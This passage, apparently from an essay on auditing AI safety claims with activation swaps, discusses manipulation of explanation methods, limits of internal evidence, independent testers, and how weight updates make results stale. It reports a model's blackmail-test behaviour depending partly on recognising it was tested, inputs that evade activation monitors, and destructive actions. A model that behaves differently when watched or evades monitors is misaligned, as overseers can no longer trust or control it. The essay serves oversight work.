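The best argument for swapping tests is that they are harder to manipulate than some of the alternatives. Many companies explain decisions with methods such as SHAP, which assigns each input feature a share of the credit for an output. Researchers have shown how to manipulate SHAP so that it credits harmless features while the model relies on a sensitive one. A swap is harder to manipulate in this way because it changes the model's computation and shows the effect on the output. If moving the representation of sex from one applicant's run into another's changes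 the score, the provider can't plausibly say that the model ignores sex at that site.

The blackmail test gives another reason to examine a model's internals. The model did not resort to blackmail in any of the 180 ordinary runs, but those results alone would not have shown that its good behaviour depended partly on recognising that it was being tested. An auditor would want to know about this dependence even if the ablation exaggerates the danger.

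### The case against

One objection to internal evidence is that a network can produce the same behaviour in several ways. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues disabled layers of Chinchilla, a 7-billion-parameter language model, and found that later layers typically made up for about 70% of the lost effect. In 2024, Bailey and colleagues attacked systems that monitor activations for signs of harmful output. They found inputs that made models produce the harmful output more than 90% of the time while the monitors detected almost none of it. Each time a monitor was retrained on the earlier attacks, a new attack could defeat it, more than 70 times in a row.

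Those monitors read activations rather than swapping them, but the same problem applies to swaps. A successful swap identifies one way a model represents harmfulness, but does not show that the model always uses that representation. Internal evidence is therefore much better for showing that a mechanism exists than for showing that a model has no dangerous ones. Gurnee and colleagues accept this limit for the J-lens and warn that a harmful behaviour might become so automatic that it bypasses the directions they can read, as the Spanish continuations did.

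The second objection is that interpretability takes a great deal of computing power and expert labour, as Sengupta and colleagues concede. They also say that activation patching does not yet scale to frontier models. The experiments on Opus 4.5 show that this is too pessimistic about the swaps themselves, which need little more computing power than ordinary runs. But searching for the right site, testing rivals and interpreting the results still take a lot of resources, and an auditor may need to do all of that for each claim. A company with hundreds of safety claims could support only a few of them this way.

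Relying on the developer's choices is a more serious problem than cost. Even if the auditor picks the test inputs, the developer can choose to test only a question with a reassuring answer. Even an honest developer will tend to look for the mechanisms it already expects. Only someone with time to explore the model can do much to correct these problems.

### Who chooses the test and who holds the model

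Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that the company ran most of the evaluations itself, with contributions from outside testers such as the UK AI Security Institute. This is a reasonable way to improve a model before release, but it gives an assessor less independent evidence than a long report may suggest, because one organisation made most of the choices.

Outside experts can influence a test without access to the model. Anthropic invited several to comment on the J-lens research before publication. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache asked whether holding one idea in mind would interfere with another task. Anthropic's researchers then ran such a test and found that the model did arithmetic moderately worse while it held an unrelated concept. The test could have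 produced evidence against their theory, but they still designed it and reported the result themselves.

Neel Nanda, who leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. These replications make it more likely that the method works in general. They do not confirm the swap rates for Sonnet 4.5 or the blackmail result, because repeating those tests requires weights that Anthropic does not publish.

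For the result to be independent, the outside tester who chooses the final inputs and adds rival explanations should also run the swaps or watch them run. The tester needs proof that the weights are the ones used in the product, such as a cryptographic fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the file. The provider should not be able to stop the tester from reporting a failure.

If the provider insists on operating the model, the tester can mix control swaps into the list. Copying an activation from a run into an identical run should leave the output unchanged. Copying all the positions in a layer from another input of the same length should reproduce that input's output. A wrong result on either would reveal a faulty interface. These controls catch honest mistakes, but a provider that wanted to deceive the tester could pass them. For a high-stakes claim, the tester therefore has to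 control the computer as well as the inputs.

In a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding third-party evaluators in AI companies. Anthropic committed to doing so, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment. An embedded evaluator could run activation swaps on unreleased models without the weights leaving the company. Over several months, the evaluator could also look for mechanisms that the company had not mentioned.

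Working inside the company does not make an evaluator independent, because the company could still limit the evaluator to prepared tools, or decide which model versions to provide and which findings may be published. The commitments would strengthen swap evidence most if they let evaluators choose their own interventions, keep a record of every run and report results that the company dislikes. A second evaluator should also be able to repeat the work, because an evaluator who stays for years may come to share the company's assumptions.

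### When an update makes a result stale

A model's weights can change enough during development to affect a swap result. Anthropic used an early version of Mythos Preview for its steering experiments on evaluation awareness. For those on destructive actions, it used a previous version in which such actions were more common. It also reports that the causal effects of individual features often changed during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. An assessor therefore cannot assume that a feature that promoted caution in an earlier version still does so in the released one.

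Gurnee and colleagues found that post-training can also change the content of a site. They gave a model a message from a user who had taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and reported that the pain was gone. At the word "is", the J-lens readout included "unsafe" and "dangerous" in the post-trained model, but only terms such as "pain" and "feels" in the same model before post-training. A swap there could therefore transplant a safety assessment in the post-trained version but not in the earlier one.

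After any change to the weights, nobody should rely on the old result until the test has been repeated. Repeating it can take little work if the provider has kept the site, alignment map, input pairs and scoring rule. If the new version scores about the same and the rival hypotheses still score poorly, the claim can reasonably carry over. If the score has fallen, the provider has to search again and test the new result on fresh inputs.

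An update can affect an audit's claims even if the model isn't retrained. A new system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions, changes the inputs and may take them outside the range the claim covers. Compressing the weights to make the model cheaper to run changes their values slightly, so the test needs to be repeated even if accuracy stays the same. A new filter that blocks harmful answers after the model has written them affects claims about what the whole product will do, but not claims about the model's activations.
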